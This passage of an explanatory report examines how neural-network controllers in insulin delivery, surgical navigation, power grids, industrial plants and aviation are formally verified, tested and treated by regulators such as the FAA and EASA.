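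The trial's registry record, reproduced in trials.co's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, describes several safeguards. All participants already used a commercial artificial pancreas, and the trial excluded anyone who was pregnant or had recently had severe low glucose, among other conditions. Staff recorded any malfunction that needed their help. The trial had no data monitoring committee and was too small to test formally whether the network was as good as the original.

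The trial was also too small to reveal rare errors. At one decision every five minutes, the 15 participants received about 3,240 decisions from the network. Even if all of them had been safe and statistically independent, the true rate of dangerous decisions could still have been as high as about one in 1,080, at 95% confidence. For a patient using the device all day, that would be about one every four days. The University of Virginia cautioned in its account of the trial, *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), that the system needed more research before patients could use it. Control-IQ, the commercial system that grew out of the university's earlier work, is in service, but it is separate from the network in the trial.

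### The missing part of the proof

Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* that two of the Virginia team's networks received regulatory clearance for clinical testing, which allows a device to be tried on people but not sold. They also explain that regulators came to trust conventional MPC programs partly because mathematicians had proved how far a program's answer could be from the ideal one. They argue that networks need similar results, which suggests that the clearance did not depend on such a proof. Neither the registry record nor the university's account mentions one.

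Common situations dominate ordinary patient data, so a network may learn them well and rare ones badly. The team's contribution is a method for building a better training set, which removes near-duplicates and keeps more examples where the original controller's dose changes quickly. In a complete set, every state has a nearby example for which the original controller gives almost the same dose. The method improved the networks' final accuracy fourfold.

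A complete training set supplies part of a proof. If f is the network and M is the original controller, the difference between their doses is at most

|f(x) − M(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − M(x′)| + |M(x′) − M(x)|.

The training set limits the last term, and engineers can measure the middle one by running the network on every example. Bounding the first term, how much the network's output changes between x and x′, still requires a verifier or a slope limit like Zakrzewski's. The training set is also complete only for the situations represented in the original data.

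A follow-up trial used a much smaller network that could run on existing pump hardware. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports on six adults who used it for seven days in ordinary life, mostly without announcing meals. They spent 66.4% of the time in range, compared with 63.3% under their usual care, and 1.6% below 70 mg/dL, compared with 0.9%. No serious adverse events occurred.

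*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that the network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for its predecessor. The review also reports that 99% of the network's small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units, and that no doses differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. The doses were compared on recorded data. If the controller chooses a dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% amounts to about three doses a day, and the 99% figure does not limit how much those doses can differ.

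A proof could supply that limit. At four bytes per number, 11 kilobytes hold about 2,800 parameters, roughly a fifth as many as one of the ACAS Xu prototypes. The network should therefore be small enough for current tools to check, for example, that it never orders an extra dose when the latest reading is below 70. Comparing the network with the original algorithm would be harder, because the verifier would also need a description of how that algorithm solves its optimisation problem.

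Other networks do more open-ended tasks than copying an algorithm. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a system whose neural network detects meals and doses insulin for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 26 minutes, but about one detection in six was false. Nobody can specify exactly which glucose patterns mean that someone has eaten, so correct meal detection is as hard to formalise as the presence of a pedestrian. Virginia has also planned a trial of an added dosing component trained by reinforcement learning, which CenterWatch's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* listed as recruiting in May 2025.

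### Colonoscopy and medical images

In surgical navigation, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023) describes networks trained to steer an endoscope through a simulated colon. The training discourages dangerous actions but cannot exclude them, so the researchers formally verify each trained network and select from those that satisfy every safety constraint. Unlike repair, this leaves the weights unchanged, but it works only if at least one trained network passes.

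A proof that covers only the steering commands is open-loop, so it doesn't account for how the bowel moves and stretches. The study used a virtual colon designed to reproduce the tissue's behaviour. Its networks count as studied rather than deployed, because the study did not test them on a patient.

Pixel changes can erase a faint sign of disease at a much smaller radius than they need to hide a dark coat against a bright wall. A lesion 10 brightness levels darker than the surrounding tissue can disappear when every pixel may change by 5 levels. The retinal-image project mentioned earlier did not use formal verification.

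### What regulators accept

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices authorised for sale in the United States had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, from The Medical Futurist, gives the previous year's total as 1,451. The count is not exact because the FDA waits to add devices whose decision summaries are not yet public, according to its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*.

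When the list had 1,247 entries, 96% of the devices had reached the market through the 510(k) route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Under this route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If a network copied an authorised controller, a proven limit on the difference between their doses would be direct evidence of equivalence.

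None of the medical studies described here reports that the FDA accepted a formal proof about a network as evidence for authorising a device. Public records cannot settle whether it ever has because, as Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the published information omits most of what manufacturers submit. The word "verification" in a public summary does not show that a manufacturer submitted a formal proof, because in medical-device regulation it usually means checking a requirement by any suitable method, including tests.

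The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. In it, the FDA asks for information about the model, its training and test data, its performance in different groups of patients, and how the manufacturer will monitor it after release. Separate guidance covers predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes future changes to the model, how it will test them and what risks they could create. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Neither document requires formal verification, but a plan could include it as a test that every new version must pass. This would suit controllers that learn from each patient, as Kovatchev hopes future versions will, because a proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones.

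In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence and, for all but the lowest-risk devices, an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. It places closed-loop treatment systems in the highest risk class. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in devices that need this assessment, including risk management, suitable data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It does not require formal proof of compliance with any of them. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

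## Industrial control: power grids, process plants and machinery

Most published proofs about neural networks for industrial control concern power grids, and none of the power-grid studies reports that a grid operator uses the network. Neural networks control real equipment elsewhere, including the cooling in Google's data centres. Google's description of that system lists run-time safeguards but no proof.

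### Deciding whether a grid is secure

Grid operators try to keep the grid working even if any single line fails, a rule known as N-1 security. To check a planned state, they simulate each failure in turn, which takes time when wind, sunshine and demand keep changing. A neural network can learn to classify the state as safe or unsafe directly. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) trained such networks on simulated data for small standard test grids. One of them was about 3,000 times as fast as the conventional calculation.

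Accuracy can be misleading here because safe states are often rare. On a grid with 14 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet), the neural network was right 99.8% of the time. But only 15 of the 1,500 test states were safe, so labeling every state unsafe would have been 99.0% accurate. On a 162-bus grid with uncertain wind and demand, accuracy was 90.5%. That network classified 3,757 test states as safe, but 609 of them, about one in six, were unsafe.

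Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used mixed-integer programming to find the largest region around a given state in which a neural network's classification never changes. Their network for a 9-bus power system has four inputs (two generators, a wind farm and a load), each scaled from 0 to 1. They proved that one version classifies every state as safe when all four inputs are at most 0.327, but simulations had found an unsafe state with no input above 0.317. The proof is correct, so the network must misclassify that state as safe. Using such a proof to show that the grid is safe also requires establishing which states are really safe.

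A small increase in load can make a grid unsafe, so a change in the network's answer isn't always a mistake. The researchers therefore checked each suspected counterexample with a conventional calculation. They found 1,152 real mistakes near the training data and retrained the 9-bus network on them. Accuracy on unseen states rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test states with a real mistake within a tenth of each input's range fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

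Impossible inputs also caused problems, as Liu found with aircraft data. The researchers tested how much wind power the 9-bus network would classify as safe. The true limit was 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity, but one version classified 99% as safe, in a state with no demand for the power. When the researchers required production to match consumption within the generators' limits, the figure fell to 89%.

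### Predicting what generators should produce

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading anything. Operators solve it repeatedly, and a network can approximate the answer much faster. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 50 nodes on a simplified version that treats voltages as constant. They then used mixed-integer programming to find the input that makes each network break a generator's limits by the most. The search ran to completion, so the result is the exact worst case for the network:

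| Grid | Maximum total demand (MW) | Average violation in tests (MW) | Worst violation in 100,000 samples (MW) | Proved worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 315 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 57 buses | 1,251 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 162 buses | 7,239 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 |
| 300 buses | 23,526 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst case is about 120 times the average, almost seven times the worst sample, and nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. On the same grid, the worst sample exceeded a power line's limit by 15.6 MW, while the proved worst case exceeded one by 510.8 MW. A proof shows that the 57-bus networks never overload a line.

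Random samples miss these cases because the worst inputs lie at the edges of the input set. Each load can vary from 60% to 100% of its maximum, and the 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If the loads vary independently, the chance that all of them fall in the upper half of their ranges in a given sample is 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹.

Small errors can also add up at a single generator. The network sets every generator except one, which makes up the difference between production and demand. If the network sets 18 generators 5 MW too low, the last one has to supply an extra 90 MW. This generator had the worst violation in 18 of the 35 networks that Venzke and colleagues trained.

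A simple way to reduce the problem is to train the network on a wider range of loads than it will face. Restricting three of the grids to loads between 68% and 92% of maximum cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original value. The operator would then need another method for loads outside that range.

The large figures may overstate the danger on a real grid. The proof allows each load to vary separately, but real loads tend to rise and fall together as the weather and time of day change, so the worst combination may never occur.

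### Training against the worst case

Developers can also penalise violations during training. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that a penalty on the training samples cut the proved worst violation of generator limits by at least 25%. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) penalised the worst violation over the whole input set, which they estimated with linear bounds at each training step after the first 50 rounds.

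Their networks handle the full problem, including voltages. One design predicts the voltage at every bus, and a program can calculate all the currents and power flows from those voltages. A verifier normally checks only whether a given limit holds, so the team ran it repeatedly to search for a tighter limit on the worst violation. For example, if the worst violation lies between 0 and 8, the program first tests whether the verifier can prove that it never exceeds 4. If the proof succeeds, 4 becomes the upper limit and the program tries 2. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the program keeps the upper limit from the last successful proof and tries a higher number.

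The results for voltage are in "per unit", where 1 is the nominal voltage:

| Grid | Ordinary training: worst in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proved limit | Worst-case training: worst in 5,000 tests | Worst-case training: proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

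Unlike the figures from Venzke and colleagues, these limits are not exact. For the retrained 793-bus network, testing found a violation of 0.05 and the upper limit is 0.35, so the true worst violation lies somewhere in that range. Operators typically keep transmission voltages within 5% to 10% of nominal, so a violation of 0.35 would be severe. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may still be too large for widespread use.

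They also write that they verified "all operational constraints" of these networks, meaning that they proved a limit on each kind of violation. Most of those limits are above zero. Only the 57-bus network is proven never to overload a line.

The new training took 28 hours instead of 20 for the largest grid. The predicted voltages also matched individual loads less well, delivering on average 84.9% of the active power correctly at each load, down from 89.5%. A network's predicted voltages could in principle satisfy every voltage limit without meeting customers' demand for power.

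Giraud and colleagues are less worried about generator limits, because a program can lower any setting that is too high to the permitted maximum. Voltages and line flows are harder to keep within limits because they depend on everything else on the grid. Lowering one generator's output also leaves a shortfall for another to supply, so the corrected settings need to be checked again.

*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) examines neural networks that choose which power lines to switch off, weighing the risk each line poses against lost supply. Solving this problem exactly took more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. A conventional program takes the network's choice and restores a workable state with as little disconnection as possible. The verification concerns the most customer demand that could still go unserved after this step.

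### Certifying each answer separately

An operator may not need a guarantee for every possible input if a program can recognise bad answers as they appear. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses two networks to do this. The first proposes generator outputs. The second supplies multipliers for the problem's constraints, similar to the proof certificates described earlier, and these multipliers establish a lower bound on the cost of any solution.

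If the proposal costs $101,000 and the multipliers show that no solution can cost less than $100,000, the proposal is within 1% of the lowest possible cost. The program accepts it if the operator has allowed a 1% gap, and otherwise discards it and runs a conventional solver. On a model of the European grid with 9,241 buses, this method was up to 925 times as fast as the solver alone, with every answer within 1% of the lowest cost.

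As with a run-time monitor, the guarantee does not depend on how well the networks perform. Klamkin and colleagues argue that judging a network by its proved worst case takes a lot of computation and is too pessimistic, since most answers are good. But their certificate concerns cost, and the model treats an overloaded line as an extra expense, so an accepted answer can still include a small overload. The certificate also relies on steps that force each network's answer to satisfy the remaining constraints.

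### What grid operators use

All the verified networks belong in the "studied" category. Their developers used standard test grids and mostly simulated demand. Klamkin and colleagues write that a lack of worst-case guarantees has held back wider use of such networks.

Other researchers have used data from real grids but have not provided proofs. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested learned controllers on operating data from the East China Grid. Three of them corrected every frequency problem but left 68, 86 and 16 cases with overloaded lines. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) used planning cases from Zhejiang province's grid company. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators including France's RTE, reports that existing learning methods struggle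 with the physical limits and long time spans of real grids.

Interest among operators is growing. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, lists security assessment among five uses of machine learning in grid operation. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) surveyed 110 experts and concluded that operators need to change how they develop tools to make faster progress without lowering testing and safety standards. Georgia Tech (August 2026) described a research network that assesses grid security and flags potentially harmful commands. Flagged commands go to a human operator or a second automated system, so the network can delay a command but does not make the final decision.

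Swissgrid, Switzerland's grid operator, uses an AI tool that forecasts the imbalance between electricity production and consumption, then automatically activates reserve energy from the cheapest suitable offers. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the tool went into live operation between January and May 2025 and that operators check its results. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* page, the company uses one kind of reserve first and keeps a faster, automatic kind for critical situations, which leaves some protection against a bad forecast. Swissgrid calls the tool's use so far a pilot application. Neither source mentions a proof or says whether the tool contains a neural network.

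### Cooling data centres and running a distillation column

Google's cooling system is a clearer example of a neural network in control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its use in several data centres. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose the action that met its safety constraints with the lowest predicted energy use.

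An earlier version had only made recommendations, which operators found took too much effort to carry out. Swissgrid's staff also made little use of their tool while it only gave advice. Direct control saved work in both cases, but it also removed the person who had approved each action, so other safeguards became more important.

Gamble and Gao list eight:

- The system discards actions when it has low confidence in its own prediction.
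- It checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local controller checks it again against its own limits.
- It monitors the equipment continuously for violations.
- A violation triggers an automatic switch to a neutral state.
- The handover is gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- The cloud system and the data centre stay in constant contact.
- Conventional rules are ready to take over.
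- Operators can override the AI at any time.

Google calls the second safeguard "two-layer verification", but it is a run-time check of a single command, not a formal proof. Such a check can enforce a limit on the command, such as the lowest permitted water temperature, but not on how the building then responds. Monitoring and the conventional backup are the safeguards for that response. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which gave up some of the possible savings, though the average saving was still about 30%.

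A learning controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa runs a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller first ran the column for 35 consecutive days. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had officially adopted it after a field test of almost a year, and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that it remains in use.

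This controller is probably not a neural network. Its name, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, suggests a kernel method, which calculates its output from the similarity between the current state and reference states. The case still shows that a plant owner may accept a learned controller after a long trial, but even a year of normal operation may include few rare faults.

### Obstacles on the track and people near machines

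Railway perception has the same difficulty as road perception, because nobody can define every obstacle in pixels. The German project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, worked on safety arguments for AI in driverless regional trains. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often an obstacle detection network for future autonomous freight trains will misclassify an image. This guarantee is statistical and depends on test images that represent the railway.

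In factories, a camera can stop a machine when a person comes too close. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that its AI camera sensor had received a functional-safety certificate at level SIL 1, and called it the first of its kind in the world. The announcement doesn't name the certifier or describe the evidence, so it is unclear whether the certifier considered a formal proof. TÜV Rheinland, which issues such certificates, includes a test report with each one that states its scope and limits. A report of that kind would be the place to look for the permitted lighting, distances and clothing.

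### What functional-safety rules ask for

The certificate refers to EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

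These rates apply to random hardware failures. The same input triggers a software fault every time, so the standard instead deals with software mainly by recommending development and checking methods. A network that fails to detect a crouching person has a software fault, so a SIL 1 certificate does not mean that a camera misses fewer than one person in 100,000 hours.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 2 to 4, meaning AI that responds to faults in a running system. Engineers often read this entry as a ban on all AI above SIL 1, but it covers only that use. The same edition recommends formal proof for checking software at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4, but this recommendation was meant for conventional programs. *Dependable Person Detection*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, concludes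 that existing standards apply the same requirements to AI as to other software but give little advice on suitable models, methods or measures of safety.

Newer documents fill part of this gap:

- **ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024)** sorts AI systems by how they affect safety and by whether existing functional-safety methods can cover them. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements.
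- **ISO/IEC TS 22440** is meant to turn that guidance into requirements. It was still in development when Fraunhofer IKS described it as the most promising standard to come.
- **ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023)** explains how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness, including its stability and the states it can lead a system into.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the closest of the three to the proofs described here. A manufacturer could follow it with a tool such as PyRAT, or with Saimple, an abstract-interpretation tool from the French company Numalis. But the standard lets the user decide how much robustness a given machine needs, so following it does not show that the machine is safe.

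From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will require manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The wording could be read to include or exclude networks whose weights are fixed after training. The regulation does not require a formal proof for either self-evolving or fixed networks.

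It does require that such a machine never act beyond its defined task and movement space. For a robot arm, engineers can write down this closed-loop property exactly, and a run-time monitor with fixed limits could enforce it.

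## What aviation authorities have accepted

An aviation authority can fund a study of a neural network, publish guidance about such networks, or agree on the evidence for one without approving any product that contains it. These steps are easy to confuse:

- **Sponsored research.** The authority pays for a study or takes part in one, but the results do not bind it. The runway-alignment study by Paul and colleagues, for example, carries a notice that it "does not constitute FAA policy".
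- **Guidance.** The authority describes the evidence it expects from future applicants, who still have to produce it.
- **An agreed means of compliance.** The authority and an applicant settle in writing which evidence will show that a particular design meets the rules. The FAA records this in an issue paper and EASA in a Certification Review Item.
- **An approved product.** The authority has examined the finished evidence and found that the design complies.

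An authority has accepted a formal proof as evidence only if an agreed means of compliance or an approval relies on it.

### The cruise-level adviser

Recommended Cruise Level is a Collins Aerospace function that suggests a suitable altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is classed DAL D, the lowest level for functions whose failure can affect safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it was chosen because its low risk let Collins and the FAA concentrate on what evidence a network needs. Kyle Ford of Collins told a 2025 conference panel that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that the goal was to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins worked with the FAA on it for more than a year.

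Collins began with a white paper that described:

- the network's design, its intended use and its ODD,
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, and
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements, including those for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, each of which is an FAA minimum performance standard for one type of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, the FAA did not lower its requirements.

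Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof in this evidence. Collins has a suitable method, which Clavière's team applied to an unnamed avionics function. Recommended Cruise Level would suit the method well, because engineers can run the original algorithm to get the right answer for any input. But even if that was the unnamed function, neither team says whether Collins submitted the proof to the FAA or produced it later. The issue paper is therefore evidence that the FAA accepted a package of design, data and test evidence, but nothing published so far shows that the package included a proof.

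It is also unclear whether the function has entered service. An issue paper settles what the applicant must show, but the FAA still has to examine the completed evidence and authorise the equipment, and someone must obtain approval to install it in an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that networks can be certified under existing processes, and Ford told the panel that "we proved it could be done". Neither reports that the equipment has been authorised or installed. Both accounts come from the applicant's side, since Ford works for Collins, as does Cofer, one of Bezzecchi's two co-authors. Neither account gives the network's size, its accuracy or the number of tests.

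### Why the usual software evidence falls short

Engineers normally trace each part of an avionics program to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests execute. If a program sounds an alarm below 1,000 feet but every test takes place above that height, the measurement shows that the alarm code never ran, so the engineers know to test at a lower altitude.

A neural network carries out essentially the same multiplications and additions for every input, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can achieve 100% code coverage. That test provides almost no evidence about how the network handles other inputs, so coverage can't reveal gaps in testing. Developers also can't trace each part of the network to a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that a large network may have thousands of weights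 that perform basic arithmetic and correspond to no particular requirement.

To fill this gap, the authorities have mostly turned to evidence about data, training and measured performance, although a proof about every input in a stated set could fill part of it.

### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA developed much of its approach in two joint projects with Daedalean, the company whose landing guidance the FAA helped test in flight. The first, from July 2019 to March 2020, examined landing guidance. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined a system that detects other aircraft with a camera. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the process that came out of this work.

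Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to the details of each item, then back up through tests at each level. The EASA and Daedalean team added steps for learning, which turned the V into a W:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the machine-learning component.
2. They collect and label data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and final testing.
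3. They choose the types of network to try and the measures of performance, then train the network.
4. They evaluate the trained network on the test data.
5. They convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
6. They check that the converted network still performs as required.
7. They confirm independently that the data were suitable and that everyone used them correctly, and then verify the requirements for the larger system.

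Most of the proofs described so far would belong to step 4, because they concern the trained network as a formula. A proof about the program that runs on the aircraft would belong to step 6.

The joint report is research, and its disclaimer rules out any expectation of a future certification. EASA turned the ideas into guidance in its concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine-learning applications, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system can also act by itself while a person oversees and can override it. The concept paper sets numbered objectives and suggests means of compliance for many of them, but states that it is not yet definitive guidance.

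EASA's definition of learning assurance also requires enough confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the finished component generalises to new data and is robust. One objective is to set numerical limits on how much worse the network may perform on new data. Developers would usually meet it with statistics, as Balduzzi and colleagues tried to do for the landing system. Another objective is to verify that the network is stable throughout its ODD. EASA suggests using a set of verification cases, including unusual ones, as evidence, so it does not expect a proof that covers every point.

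### What EASA expects of formal methods

The concept paper mentions formal methods under two of its objectives, and it is more confident about one than the other.

EASA suggests testing robustness in adverse conditions with snow or fog, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs designed to mislead the network. It calls formal methods "promising" for this objective but says they appear to be "limited to local evaluations". Its example is a tool that searches for misleading inputs, which the developers then add to the training data. Used this way, a verifier supplies counterexamples but no guarantee. EASA also warns that returning to an earlier step after the final evaluation may spoil the test data, so the developers may have to collect a new set.

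Under the second objective, applicants must verify that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer has not harmed the properties they defined for it. EASA expects this to require "specific verification methods", and gives formal methods as the example. This is the concept paper's strongest statement in favour of formal methods, but it does not make them a requirement, because another passage says that developers could run the same test data on the converted network and obtain the same results.

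The choice matters because of rounding. EASA lists Winograd's algorithm among the optimisations that developers may use at this stage, provided they confirm that the network's behaviour stays within agreed tolerances. Jia and Rinard found more failures of proved properties with this algorithm than with any other implementation they tried. Even a tolerance of 0.001 on each score would allow conversion to reverse the order of two labels whose scores differ by less than 0.002. Rerunning the test data would reveal this only if the top two scores for a test image were that close.

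EASA left some of the detail to a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 on a budget of about €1.46 million, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. Airbus Protect was the contractor and worked with the French metrology laboratory LNE and with Numalis, the maker of Saimple. They were to find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of the final report. They studied generalisation, data completeness and robustness. Like the ForMuLA project on bearing life, MLEAP informs EASA's guidance but does not commit EASA to accept a particular tool or proof.

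### From guidance to rules

A concept paper can guide individual projects, but it is not a regulation. EASA's rulemaking task on AI, RMT.0742, responds to the EU AI Act. Under its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task aims to make AI trustworthy enough for safe use in aviation and to enable its use in particular aviation domains.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to incorporate this general framework into the regulations for each domain. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving towards such requirements.

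EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and opened it for ten weeks of comment. According to EASA, the new issue covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation). The 2024 issue dealt mainly with supervised learning, in which developers supply the correct answer for each training example. Boeing's avoidance network learned by trial and error, so the 2024 issue's detailed guidance did not cover it.

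### The approvals expected in 2025

EASA can approve a network before the new regulations are in place by applying the concept paper's objectives to a single project through special conditions and Certification Review Items. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that several manufacturers had already applied for approval this way, and that EASA expected to grant the first formal approvals by the end of the year.

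*EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, an undated article by Dubois, names runway overrun alerting as a possible first application, followed by traffic detection, within 12 months. A runway overrun system warns the crew if the aircraft may not be able to stop before the end of the runway.

EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliner in July 2026, after Brazil's authority had certified it. The evidence doesn't support treating this as the predicted first approval. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) says the system uses "predictive algorithms" and does not mention machine learning. An algorithm can use ordinary physics to predict a stopping distance from speed, weight and braking.

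EASA (2026) summarised its AI work in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The paper lists the concept papers, the rule proposal and MLEAP, but names no approved machine-learning product. An approval would have been an obvious example, so its absence suggests, but does not prove, that EASA had granted none by then. There is no public confirmation that the approvals expected by the end of 2025 were granted.

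### The FAA starts from individual projects

EASA wrote general guidance first and expects approvals to follow. The FAA prefers to learn from actual projects, such as the cruise-level adviser, and generalise later. The FAA's roadmap starts from existing aviation rules, which require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, and calls for new methods only where existing ones are inadequate.

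The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers of learned AI can complete the safety work before the aircraft flies, and must repeat the necessary parts for each new version. The FAA regards learning AI as a research topic for now. The focus on learned AI favours formal verification, since a proof applies only to fixed weights.

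The roadmap divides the approval of a learned network into two steps. Engineers first treat the network as a mathematical function, then assess its implementation, which the FAA calls "entirely traditional". The weak point is between the two steps, because rounding can break a property proved for the function even when the program is written correctly.

The FAA has also told industry which characteristics of a trained network it wants applicants to address. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six. The last column below compares them with the methods described in earlier sections and does not come from the FAA:

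| Characteristic | What it describes | What a formal proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Little, because engineers can run the network on all the data |
| Behaviour | The outputs inside the ODD and outside it | Limits on the output for every input in a stated set |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | A worst case, but no average |
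| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | Nothing directly |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | A guaranteed maximum change |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | A limit on the error between data points, if they form a fine enough grid |

Applicants would have to write requirements based on these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. A proof would be most useful for sensitivity and behaviour. Statistics would still be needed for expected error and confidence, however good verifiers become.

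Formal methods appear in the roadmap mainly as a research subject. The FAA wanted to assess whether formal and numerical methods could provide useful measures of a network's performance, and scheduled a study of numerical methods for the second quarter of 2026. It planned to issue papers in early 2026 on settled policy for specific uses of AI, but gave no date for advisory circulars, which would describe means of compliance for applicants in general.

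The roadmap also raises the question of why a run-time monitor's backup, if it can guarantee safety, should not be used all the time. Boeing's taxiing aircraft could not rely on its backup alone because the backup could only slow down or stop the aircraft. For other systems, an applicant would have to show that the backup is safe and that the network does something useful that the backup cannot.

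The roadmap also describes the risk models of ACAS X as "developed through machine learning". Because ACAS X relies on a lookup table, it is not a precedent for approving a neural network.

### Research for the FAA in 2026

Two research reports from 2026 go further than the agency's policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. It evaluates verification and run-time assurance methods, and recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. The roadmap takes a more cautious approach to new processes and aims to keep existing ones wherever they work.

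Paul and colleagues explore how an applicant might argue for a network at DAL A. They use the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative means of compliance for software that existing standards do not suit. A product needs three properties:

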